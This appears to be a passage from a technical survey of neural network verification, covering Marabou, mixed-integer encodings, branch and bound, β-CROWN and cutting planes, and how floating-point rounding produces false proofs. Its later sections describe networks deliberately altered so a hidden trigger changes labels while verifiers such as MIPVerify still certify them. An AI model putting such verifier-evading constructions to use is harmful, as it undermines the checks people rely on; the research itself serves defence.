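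These times also reflect newer hardware, including graphics processors, but much of the improvement came early, from better bounds. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* already reported that Neurify, which relied on linear relaxations, was up to 5,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own linear-programming engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes later improvements to the tool, including a faster way to handle splits. Adding the equation p = a during the search forces the solver to recompute the tableau. Marabou 2.0 instead introduces a variable s = p − a, with s ≥ 0, before the search starts. An upper bound of 0 on s makes the neuron active, and an upper bound of 0 on p makes it inactive. Splitting and backtracking then change only bounds, which reduced the running time of the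 simplex engine by more than half.

A method called DeepSoI has also replaced Reluplex's pair-by-pair repairs as the default. It adds up the violations of all the ReLU pairs and tries to reduce the total to zero, using random steps within a convex relaxation. In the example, one can measure a pair's violation by how far p exceeds max(0, a). Any point with y ≥ 2.5 has p + q ≥ 2.5, but the true ReLU outputs add up to at most 2, so the total violation is at least 0.5. The search therefore cannot reach zero, and the solver has to split on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

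Marabou 2.0 also computes DeepPoly or CROWN bounds for the whole network whenever it reaches a new search state, whereas Reluplex derived its bounds from the tableau alone.

To use several processors, Marabou divides a query into parts, each with a time limit. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of an input between 0 and 4. If the query times out, Marabou can try the ranges [0, 2] and [2, 4] separately, with a longer limit, and divide them again if necessary. Dividing input ranges works best for networks with few inputs, and by default Marabou 2.0 does this only if there are ten or fewer. With more than ten, it splits on ReLUs.

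Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Marabou still calculates in floating point, but it can record proof certificates for a separate checker. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), this checker can call the SMT solver cvc5 where numerical errors interfere with the check.

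Marabou came second in VNN-COMP 2023 and scored highest among the verifiers that ran without a graphics processor. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) list the same version of Marabou's code, so the 2024 entry was apparently unchanged. Marabou is not among the 13 entrants of 2026. The leading tools now run bound propagation on graphics processors. Marabou 2.0 did not support this when Wu and colleagues described it.

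Researchers still build on this work. PICID extends Marabou, which is also Vehicle's default verifier. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply Reluplex to the fully connected layers of a small digit classifier and try to turn its counterexamples back into images. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that the label stays the same if each feature entering those layers changes by at most 0.2. At 0.3, it found features that the network classifies as a 5. The proof covers changes to those features, which are not the same as small changes to the pixels.

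Linear programming is also still a component of other verifiers. For this, NeuralSAT uses Gurobi and nnenum uses GLPK, the solver on which Katz and colleagues built Reluplex.

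## Splitting on ReLU phases: integer programming and branch and bound

A mixed-integer program can represent a ReLU exactly, whereas a linear program can only enclose it in a triangle. Mixed-integer programs require some variables to be integers, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record a neuron's phase. Solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX split on these variables and solve a linear program for each case. Newer verifiers also split, but they replace the linear programs with bound propagation, which runs on graphics processors. Unless stated otherwise, the verdicts in this section concern the idealised network over the real numbers.

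### One binary variable per ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Write h for its output and d for a variable that must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·d

h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If d = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining inequality in each case repeats a known bound, z ≥ l or z ≤ u. Stable neurons need no binary variable because their output is always z or always 0.

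If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding becomes the triangle relaxation, as Bunel and colleagues prove. For a fixed z, the upper limit u·d on h rises with d and the upper limit z − l·(1 − d) falls, so h reaches its maximum where the two are equal. This happens at d = (z − l) / (u − l), where both limits equal u·(z − l) / (u − l), which is the chord forming the upper edge of the triangle.

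In the example network, the relaxed program reaches y = 3 at the input (1, 0) by setting d to 3/4 for both neurons, which allows each ReLU output to be 1.5. A value of 3/4 corresponds to neither phase.

Several early encodings replaced both bounds with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u. The encoding is still exact when d is 0 or 1, but its relaxation is looser. For a neuron with bounds [−0.2, 1.7], M is 1.7, and the chord's largest error grows from about 0.18 to 0.85. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they make the encoding unsound. If a verifier wrongly used u = 1 for neuron a, the encoding would exclude the input (1, 1), where a = 2, even if that input were a counterexample.

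### How the solver reaches a verdict

The solver first solves the relaxed program, usually by the simplex method. If every binary variable in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution describes a real run of the network. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable d with a fractional value and creates two cases, d = 0 and d = 1. Fixing d changes only its bounds, so simplex can continue from the previous tableau instead of starting again.

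A case needs no further splitting if its linear program has no solution or if its bound already satisfies the property. The solver stops with a counterexample as soon as it finds a solution that violates the property and has every binary variable equal to 0 or 1. It stops with a proof when no cases remain. In practice, solvers accept values within a small tolerance of 0 or 1, which is one way they can produce false proofs.

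### MIPVerify

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) showed how much depends on the bounds. Its verifier, MIPVerify, tightens a bound only where this could simplify the encoding. It first computes interval bounds, which are exact for the first layer because the inputs vary independently. If a neuron is still unstable, it solves linear programs for tighter bounds, stopping as soon as the neuron is proved stable. It also drops any wrong label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another label.

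Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of these choices by removing them one at a time. They tested each version on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, allowing each pixel of an image to change by up to 0.1.

| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image | Mean cases explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s | 1.9 | none |
| Linear programs for every bound, without intervals first | 7.8 s | 1.9 | none |
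| Bounds computed for all valid images, not just the allowed changes | 58 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One constant M in place of l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The third row excludes about an hour spent on bounds that all images share. In the last row, computing bounds took 4,465 of the 4,598 seconds.

Using the complete version, Tjeng and colleagues found that this network misclassified 4.38% of the 10,000 MNIST test images or could be made to by an allowed change, and proved it robust on the rest. Projected gradient descent had found only 4.11%, missing 27 images. It missed far more in a network trained and tested with changes of up to 0.4, where it found 39.22% and the exact figure was 48.98%.

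The number of ReLUs did not determine how long a proof took:

| Digit classifier | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Wrong labels dropped, on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
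| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The smallest network was the slowest to verify, and MIPVerify could establish only that between 14.36% and 30.81% of its test images were vulnerable. For a colour-photograph classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, which had also been trained for provable robustness, MIPVerify reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images.

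Tjeng and colleagues' method found the smallest change that causes a misclassification 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although the Reluplex times came from another group's experiments. Incomplete verifiers were much less precise. When changes were measured by the largest change in any pixel, the largest change these verifiers could prove safe was on average less than half the true limit.

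### Branch and bound

Integer-programming solvers, Planet and Reluplex all divide a problem into cases and discard those that cannot contain a counterexample. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) described these methods as variants of branch and bound in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. They expressed the property as a number that is positive when the property holds, such as 2.5 − y, and then searched for its minimum.

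The algorithm keeps a list of open cases. At each step it takes one case, splits it, and computes a lower bound on the minimum in each part. If the bound is positive, the part cannot contain a counterexample, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm also evaluates the network at some inputs in each part, and any input that gives a negative result is a counterexample. It returns a proof when the list is empty.

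Each verifier needs a rule for picking the next case, a way to split it and a way to bound the parts. The table uses the classification in the longer 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues. ReluVal is an earlier tool by the same developers as Neurify, and Bunel and colleagues built the verifiers in the last three rows.

| Verifier | What it splits | How it chooses | How it bounds a case |
|---|---|---|---|
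| Reluplex | phases | the ReLU that needed too many repairs | simplex with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u |
| Planet | phases | no ranking | linear program with triangles |
| ReluVal | inputs | gradient of the output | linear expressions in the inputs |
| Neurify | phases | gradient of the output | linear program |
| BaBSB | inputs | estimated gain from halving each input | linear program, triangles recomputed |
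| reluBaB | phases | first unstable neuron | linear program, triangles recomputed |
| BaBSR | phases | a score for each unstable neuron | linear program, triangles from cheaper bounds |

Reluplex has the weakest relaxation in this comparison. It allows both ReLU outputs in the example to reach 2 at the input (1, 0), so its first bound on y is 4 instead of 3.

### Three cases that prove y ≤ 2.5

Branch and bound with triangle relaxations works as follows on the example network. Each bound is an upper bound on y, so a case can be discarded once its bound is 2.5 or less.

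| Case | Largest y in the relaxation | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no phase fixed | 3 | (1, 0) | split on a |
| a ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | proved |
| a ≥ 0 | 3 | (1, 1) | split on b |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | proved |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 2 | anywhere with x1 = 1 | proved |

When a ≤ 0, the output is just ReLU(b), which is at most 2. When a ≥ 0, ReLU(a) equals a, but ReLU(b) still has its chord as an upper limit. This gives

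y ≤ a + 0.5·b + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The bounds on b cannot improve when a ≥ 0, because b still ranges from −2 to 2. After the second split no neuron is unstable, so the last two bounds are exact. The three proved cases cover the whole input square, so y ≤ 2.5 holds over the reals. As before, the margin of 0.5 easily covers the rounding error, so the proof also applies to the binary32 program.

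### Splitting inputs instead of phases

A verifier can also split an input's range in half. Both halves always contain inputs, and splitting this way narrows the bounds on neurons in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron's phase may not narrow the bounds in earlier layers.

Suppose the verifier must prove y ≤ 2.5 in the example and first halves the range of x1. The part with x1 ≤ 0 has a bound of 4/3 and needs no further split. In the part with x1 ≥ 0, both pre-activations lie in [−1, 2], their chords are (2/3)·(z + 1), and the bound on y is 8/3. Halving the range of x1 again in this part gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so the proof takes three boxes. If the verifier starts with x2 instead, each half has a bound of 8/3 and needs another split, so the proof takes four boxes.

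Input splitting cannot prove the tighter property y ≤ 2. One box always contains the corner (1, 1), where a = 2 and b = 0, however often the verifier halves the inputs. Within that box b takes both signs, so b's chord is above zero at the corner and the bound on y stays above 2. Phase splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases.

Bunel and colleagues found that the best method depended on the number of inputs. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, BaBSB solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB used Gurobi for its linear programs and Reluplex used GLPK, which may be slower, but BaBSB also examined far fewer cases. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, BaBSB performed badly because it has to estimate the gain from halving each pixel's range, and BaBSR did best overall.

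Current tools often support splitting on both inputs and ReLU phases. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLU phases on larger ones, while CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

### Choosing what to split

The simplest rule for splitting inputs halves the longest side of the box. BaBSB tries each input, computes a quick bound for both halves, and picks the input whose split most improves the worse of the two bounds. In the example, the worse bound is 8/3 for either input, so the two inputs tie. Bunel and colleagues mention that one could compare the better halves instead, which would favour x1. On ACAS Xu, BaBSB explored about a tenth as many cases as the longest-side rule.

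For phases, trying every neuron would be slow in a network with thousands of them. BaBSR scores all unstable neurons in a single backward pass. Let s = u / (u − l) be the slope of the chord, c the neuron's bias, and ν the coefficient that reaches the neuron in the pass, which is positive when the bound relies on the chord. The score is

| min(s·ν·c, (s − 1)·ν·c) − s·l·max(ν, 0) |,

and BaBSR splits the neuron with the largest score. The last term measures how far the chord lies above the ReLU at zero, multiplied by the neuron's effect on the output.

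In the example, both neurons have a score of 1. Splitting on neuron a lowers the bound by 1 in the inactive case but leaves it unchanged in the active case. The score also ignores how a split affects other neurons. Bunel and colleagues built networks whose neurons are strongly correlated within each layer. On these networks, BaBSR was among the worst phase-splitting methods, and a general integer-programming solver did best.

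Filtered smart branching (FSB) corrects some of these errors. It takes the few neurons with the best BaBSR scores, computes actual bounds for the cases that splitting each one would create, and splits the neuron that gives the largest improvement. Other researchers have trained a graph neural network to choose which neuron to split.

Better bounds can also take too long to compute. On ACAS Xu, Reluplex spent an average of 0.3 seconds on each case and Planet 1.5 milliseconds, while reluBaB, which recomputes all its triangles, took 1.7 seconds. The extra time was worthwhile on these small networks, where reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet with the same kind of relaxation. But on the digit classifiers, reluBaB solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. Even BaBSR needed several seconds for each linear program on the network with 4,804 ReLUs, and Bunel and colleagues identified these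 programs as the main bottleneck.

### β-CROWN: split constraints without a linear program

Bound propagation is much faster than linear programming, but in its basic form it cannot make full use of a split. On the branch where a ≤ 0, it can replace ReLU(a) with 0, but when it reaches the inputs it still takes the minimum over the whole box, including points where a is positive.

The property y ≥ x1 shows the problem. In the case a ≤ 0, the output is ReLU(b), which is at least α·b for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

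y − x1 ≥ α·b − x1 = (α − 1)·x1 − α·x2,

and the minimum over the box is −1 for every α. α-CROWN proved this property without splitting, so the split has made the bound worse.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with Lagrange multipliers. In the case a ≤ 0, the term β·a is never positive if β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound is safe:

y − x1 ≥ α·b − x1 + β·a = (α + β − 1)·x1 + (β − α)·x2.

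With α = β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, which proves the case. In the case a ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·a instead, and the same values give a bound of 0.

In a deeper network, β-CROWN adds one such term for every split neuron when the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimise β as α-CROWN optimises the slopes. With the best α and β, the result equals the optimum of the linear program with the same splits and neuron bounds. β-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than that program, because it can optimise the bounds on hidden neurons, which are fixed in the linear program.

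The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x1 is at most −0.5 and the verifier has assumed a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. Each assumption can hold alone, but they cannot both hold, because a + b = 2·x1 ≤ −1. With the same β for both neurons, the verifier subtracts β·(a + b) from its lower bound, which raises the bound by at least β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound can grow without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so branch and bound with CROWN is incomplete unless a linear-programming solver checks for empty cases.

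All cases share the same weights and differ only in their phases, bounds and multipliers. A graphics processor can therefore bound many of them in one batch. The effect is visible on a standard set of 100 robustness properties for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Method | Mean time | Mean number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming with Planet's bounds | 2,850 s | not reported | 68% |
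| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation on a GPU, without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, neurons chosen by BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, neurons chosen by FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The methods did not all run on the same hardware, but with the same selection rule, β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches as the linear-programming version in a tenth of the time. The averages also depend heavily on the time limit. If each timeout counts as an hour, the three timeouts in the last row account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average.

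If the verifier stops early, the weakest bound among the open cases is still valid for the whole problem. Wang and colleagues used this bound when they tested their verifier, β-CROWN, on a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. β-CROWN proved 70.5% of the test images robust, taking about 21 seconds per image. A verifier based on semidefinite programming had proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

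### Cutting planes from an integer-programming solver

Even millions of fast splits may not be enough to prove a property if each bound is loose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that integer-programming solvers sometimes proved difficult properties with little or no branching after tightening the relaxation with cutting planes. These cutting planes may combine neurons from several layers and may include the phase variables d.

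Their method, GCP-CROWN, brings such inequalities into bound propagation with one multiplier for each. The joint constraint from the section on abstraction, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ x1 + 1, is a simple example. Since x1 + 1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) is never negative, adding β times this expression to y still gives an upper bound:

y ≤ ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + β·(x1 + 1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)).

With β = 1 this gives the same bound of 2 as before, now without a linear program.

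Zhang and colleagues obtained their cutting planes from CPLEX with its branching turned off. CPLEX runs on ordinary processors while bound propagation splits neurons on the graphics processor, and the verifier, GCP-CROWN, adds cutting planes as they arrive. The cutting planes describe the problem before any split, so they are valid in every case that splitting creates. GCP-CROWN handles the easiest cases first and leaves the hard ones until stronger cutting planes are available. If CPLEX finds no cutting planes, the method is the same as β-CROWN.

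GCP-CROWN solved all 100 of the CIFAR-10 properties above in an average of 4 seconds, with 2,581 branches instead of β-CROWN's 208,018. VNN-COMP 2021 included a harder set of 30 properties, of which attacks had shown that at most 27 were true. The best competitors had proved 11 of them, and GCP-CROWN proved 22 or 23 (the paper's text and table differ). Integer programming with bounds from α-CROWN proved 15 without specialised branching, which supports the view that the other verifiers fell short because they lacked cutting planes.

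### Cutting planes from finished cases

CPLEX may find no cutting planes for a large network before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore derive cutting planes from cases the verifier has already proved. Their method, BICCOS, works without an integer-programming solver.

Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so d1 + d3 ≥ 1. In general, if a proved case has k neurons fixed as active and some others fixed as inactive, the new inequality is

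(sum of d over the active neurons) − (sum of d over the inactive neurons) ≤ k − 1.

This inequality expresses the same information as a learned clause in an SMT solver, in a form that bound propagation can use. Unlike the joint constraint above, it may exclude real behaviours of the network, but only those the verifier has already shown to satisfy the property.

These inequalities are useless in the search that produced them unless the verifier strengthens them. If the verifier split on neuron 1 first, every case on the other side of the tree already has d1 = 1, so d1 + d3 ≥ 1 holds automatically. BICCOS therefore tries to remove unnecessary splits from the proof. It keeps neurons with positive multipliers, drops some of the others that contributed least to the bound, and checks whether the remaining splits still give a proof. In the three-case proof above, b ≤ 0 alone gives y ≤ 2, so a ≥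 0 is unnecessary and the inequality reduces to d_b = 1.

BICCOS also begins with a short search that grows several trees from different splits. An inequality found in one tree is valid in all of them. BICCOS then continues with a single tree and explores the cases with the fewest splits first, since these produce the most general inequalities.

The table shows the number of properties proved on five benchmarks. The last column is an upper limit on how many could be true.

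| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with CPLEX | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 properties from VNN-COMP 2022 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |
| Digit classifier trained on attacked images | 142 | 141 | 151 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier trained on attacked images | 95 | 98 | 109 | 130 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are too large for CPLEX to help. On these networks, BICCOS proves five or six more properties than β-CROWN, a modest gain that leaves 43 of the CIFAR-100 properties undecided. Zhou and colleagues can also combine both kinds of cutting plane on small enough networks.

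α,β-CROWN includes all these methods, and Ladner and colleagues report that it still uses integer programming with α-CROWN bounds on smaller networks. Bright, a newer tool in the 2026 competition, can hand individual cases to an integer-programming solver during its search. The theorems behind β-CROWN and its extensions assume exact arithmetic, but α,β-CROWN evaluates the bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

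## How rounding defeats a proof made over the real numbers

Most verifiers prove properties of the idealised network, and many of them do so with floating-point calculations of their own. A proof can therefore be wrong about the deployed network for three reasons:

- The network rounds its intermediate results, and the verifier ignored this.
- The verifier's own solver rounds, or accepts constraints that hold only approximately, and returns a wrong verdict.
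- The deployed network uses a number format or evaluation order that the verifier did not assume.

Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would remove only the solver's errors. The other two problems occur in the example network. When x1 is kept below 1, the property y < 2 is true over the reals but false in binary32, and one of the violations disappears if the runtime keeps a and b in binary64.

### Rounding in the network's execution

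Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs about networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained two small convolutional classifiers, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. From each data set they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for digits and 2/255 for photographs. They then darkened each image to try to reach the point where MIPVerify could still prove it robust but would fail if the brightness dropped by another 10^-7 of its original value.

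At such a point, some allowed change gives a wrong label almost the same score as the correct one, so rounding alone can reverse their order. Jia and Rinard took the worst allowed image that MIPVerify could find and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10^-7, staying within the allowed range. They did this for five implementations of convolution, all in binary32. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs they refuted with each implementation.

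| Implementation of convolution | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In total, the searches found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, did worst. The unsuccessful searches started too far from the boundary, either because MIPVerify had timed out or because its arithmetic differed from the implementation's.

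In a separate measurement, Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by at most 10^-6, too little to change any neuron's phase. In real arithmetic, the scores would have changed in proportion to the change in the pixel, but rounding made the computed scores fluctuate irregularly.

Some of the 82 false proofs may still be due to the solver. Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of 3 × 10^-6 in the margins that MIPVerify computed, 30 times the precision they were aiming for.

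Loose bounds gave some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. This protection failed when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights. They then refuted a proof by CROWN on all five implementations. When a layer's neurons are always active, verifiers often save time by merging it with the next layer, multiplying the weights of the two. This is exact over the reals but rounds differently from computing the layers one after the other.

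Murray separated the network's rounding from the verifier's by testing a tool that calculates with exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues had built and formally verified this tool. It accepts an image if the correct label's score exceeds every other score by more than L·ε, where ε is the largest allowed change to the image, measured in Euclidean distance, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two scores. L overestimates how quickly this difference can shrink, which might have been enough to offset the rounding errors.

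It was not always enough. Murray tested three ordinarily trained classifiers, for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each classifier and format, a search near the boundary between two labels collected 30 false proofs:

| Format | Unit roundoff | Perturbation sizes ε with false proofs |
|---|---|---|
| binary16 (half precision) | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| binary32 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
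| binary64 | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

The smallest perturbation in each row is close to the format's unit roundoff. The standard perturbation sizes for these classifiers are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least 70,000 times the binary32 values in the table.

At the standard sizes, Murray found no false proof for any test image. The search ran a 200-step gradient attack with five restarts on every certified image and considered only changed images with 8-bit pixels. A proof would fail only if the combined rounding errors for the original and changed images exceeded the original's spare margin plus the tool's overestimate, and in binary32 these errors are tiny. The search could have missed a counterexample, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof.

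It also depends on the size of the rounding errors, which the tool never checks. Murray altered the parameters of the three networks so that large numbers entered the calculation and later cancelled. This hardly changes the outputs over the reals, but in binary32 small terms can be lost when added to large ones, as the 1 is in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In the digit classifier, these errors made the gap between the computed and real-valued outputs about a million times as large as before.

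With these alterations, Murray refuted proofs at the standard perturbation sizes for 24 digits (0.25% of the certified test images), 204 clothing images (2.5%) and 370 photographs (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher because the search was incomplete. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two classifiers lost less than two percentage points.

### Rounding and tolerances in the verifier

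A solver can also be wrong about the idealised network. By default, Gurobi lets a solution violate a constraint by up to 10^-6 and an integer variable differ from a whole number by up to 10^-5 (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*).

In the mixed-integer encoding of the example network, the solver therefore treats a phase variable d of 10^-5 as 0. The constraint h ≤ u·d, with u = 2, then lets an inactive neuron output 2 × 10^-5. At the input (1, 1) this allows y = 2.00002, an apparent counterexample to y ≤ 2. Running the network on that input gives y = 2, which shows that the counterexample is false.

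A false proof is harder to notice. MIPVerify can search for the smallest margin between the correct score and the others. If the true minimum is just below zero and the solver stops at a value just above zero, the network appears robust. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, the company cannot prove mathematically that a solution to a problem with integer variables is truly optimal.

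Rounding errors can also be far larger than these tolerances. In binary64, evaluating 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 from left to right gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 2020. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks in which a small term like the 2020 decides the label. The networks preserve this term by adding it last, but a mixed-integer solver may lose it by rearranging its equations in ways that users can hardly control.

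The properties in this study are false both over the reals and in the deployed network, so a complete verifier should have refuted them. But on the simplest networks, MIPVerify returned a false proof for all 8,500 parameter settings, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

Zombori and colleagues then hid such a component in the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had tested with MIPVerify. A small change to one pixel now made the network mislabel any image it had classified correctly, so every test image was either misclassified or vulnerable. MIPVerify still reported that share as 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

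Changing every weight at random by a tiny relative amount is a partial defence. The large terms no longer cancel exactly, and the label stops depending on the small term. This switches off the hidden behaviour in about half of the cases. Zombori and colleagues also tested three altered networks in which the behaviour remained. MIPVerify found the problem for 75.85% of test images with relative changes of up to 10^-3, 91.03% with changes up to 10^-6, and 98.3% with changes up to 10^-9. The two smaller amounts did not affect the original classifier's accuracy or its verified robustness.

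Preliminary tests suggested that other verifiers had similar problems. With the altered classifier, Neurify returned "safe" for all 1,000 images, but some of its bounds were infinite, which may indicate a software fault. Nnenum returned "safe" for 180 of 980 images, and RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly with integer programming, for 33 of 980. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, gave the right answer on the simple network but could not process the classifier. Szász and colleagues later found that DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the binary64 version of β-CROWN produced no false proofs on this classifier. This supports the view that the integer-programming step caused RefinePoly's errors.

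Rounding also affects verifiers without such a step. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) studied robustness radii, the distances within which a tool guarantees that the label cannot change. For a linear classifier that labels inputs by the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w, and rounding can make the computed value too large. On an unmodified neural network that classifies digits, their attack found a differently labelled input inside the computed radius in up to 15% of cases. The rate was lower but still above zero when they used a guaranteed upper bound on each perturbation's length instead of an ordinary floating-point result.

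Reducing the radius slightly does not reliably solve the problem. Jin and colleagues found cases where even a reduction of 0.1 was not enough, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a perturbation of 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. A safety margin has to come from an analysis of the actual operations, as the bound of 3 × 2^-24 for the example network does.

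### An order or format that the verifier did not assume

A verifier may account for rounding correctly but still analyse the wrong program if it assumes a different grouping of additions from the one the hardware uses. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*. They filled a 100 × 100 matrix with the value 0.01 and used matrix multiplication to add up the squares of all the entries, which should give 1. An Nvidia A100 graphics processor returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two processors grouped the additions differently.

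Interval arithmetic gives safe bounds on a sum if it adds the terms in the same order and floating-point format as the program. Szász and colleagues prove this by showing that the program's result lies between the verifier's two bounds after each addition. This holds for any rounding mode the program uses, because rounding preserves order.

The guarantee does not extend to other orders, as two sums in binary32 show:

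| Terms | Exact sum | Smallest terms first | Largest term first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24, 1, 1 | 2^24 + 2 | 2^24 + 2 | 2^24 |
| 2^24, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 | 2^24 + 3.75 | 2^24 + 4 | 2^24 + 6 |

The first row is the earlier example without its final subtraction. If interval arithmetic adds the 1s first, it returns only the value 2^24 + 2 and misses the result 2^24.

It would be enough to compute the lower bound in the order that gives the smallest result and the upper bound in the order that gives the largest. But sorting the terms does not reliably find these orders, because starting with the largest term gives the smaller result in the first row and the larger result in the second, where each 1.25 rounds up to 2.

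More elaborate bounds have the same weakness. For a sum of constants, DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ also widens its intervals to allow for rounding, but only by a limited amount. If a program adds nine 1s to 2^24 one at a time, the total stays at 2^24. If DeepZ adds the 1s first, its lower bound is about 2^24 + 4, which is higher than the program's total.

To test these results in practice, Szász and colleagues altered the digit classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used, producing versions whose predicted labels change with the number format or the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in binary64 and 0.11% in binary32, and another did the reverse.

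Three further versions depended on the order of addition and were increasingly hard for verifiers. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The version easiest for verifiers, run with PyTorch on a GPU, classified 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% in batches of one.

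They then ran ten verifier configurations on the altered networks, using the first 100 test images. The configurations included MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and three versions of β-CROWN.

| What changes the labels | Environments in which it happened | Configurations that returned false proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A format other than the verifier's | the other format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
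| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

False proofs were common. For the hardest version and for the change of format, MIPVerify reported 97 of the 100 images as robust, the same number as for the original classifier. On the easiest version, every configuration succeeded because bounds computed in the usual order include the altered output.

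β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN ignore rounding. DeepPoly and DeepZ account for it, but they ran in binary64 and so missed a change that appeared only in binary32. The tests did not include GPUPoly, which Müller and colleagues designed to account for every order of floating-point operations.

None of the eight environments triggered the altered behaviour of the hardest version. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because listing every order of operations a complex system might use is very difficult. Their argument is reasonable for a system whose order varies between runs, but a developer who can enforce one known order needs a proof only for that order.

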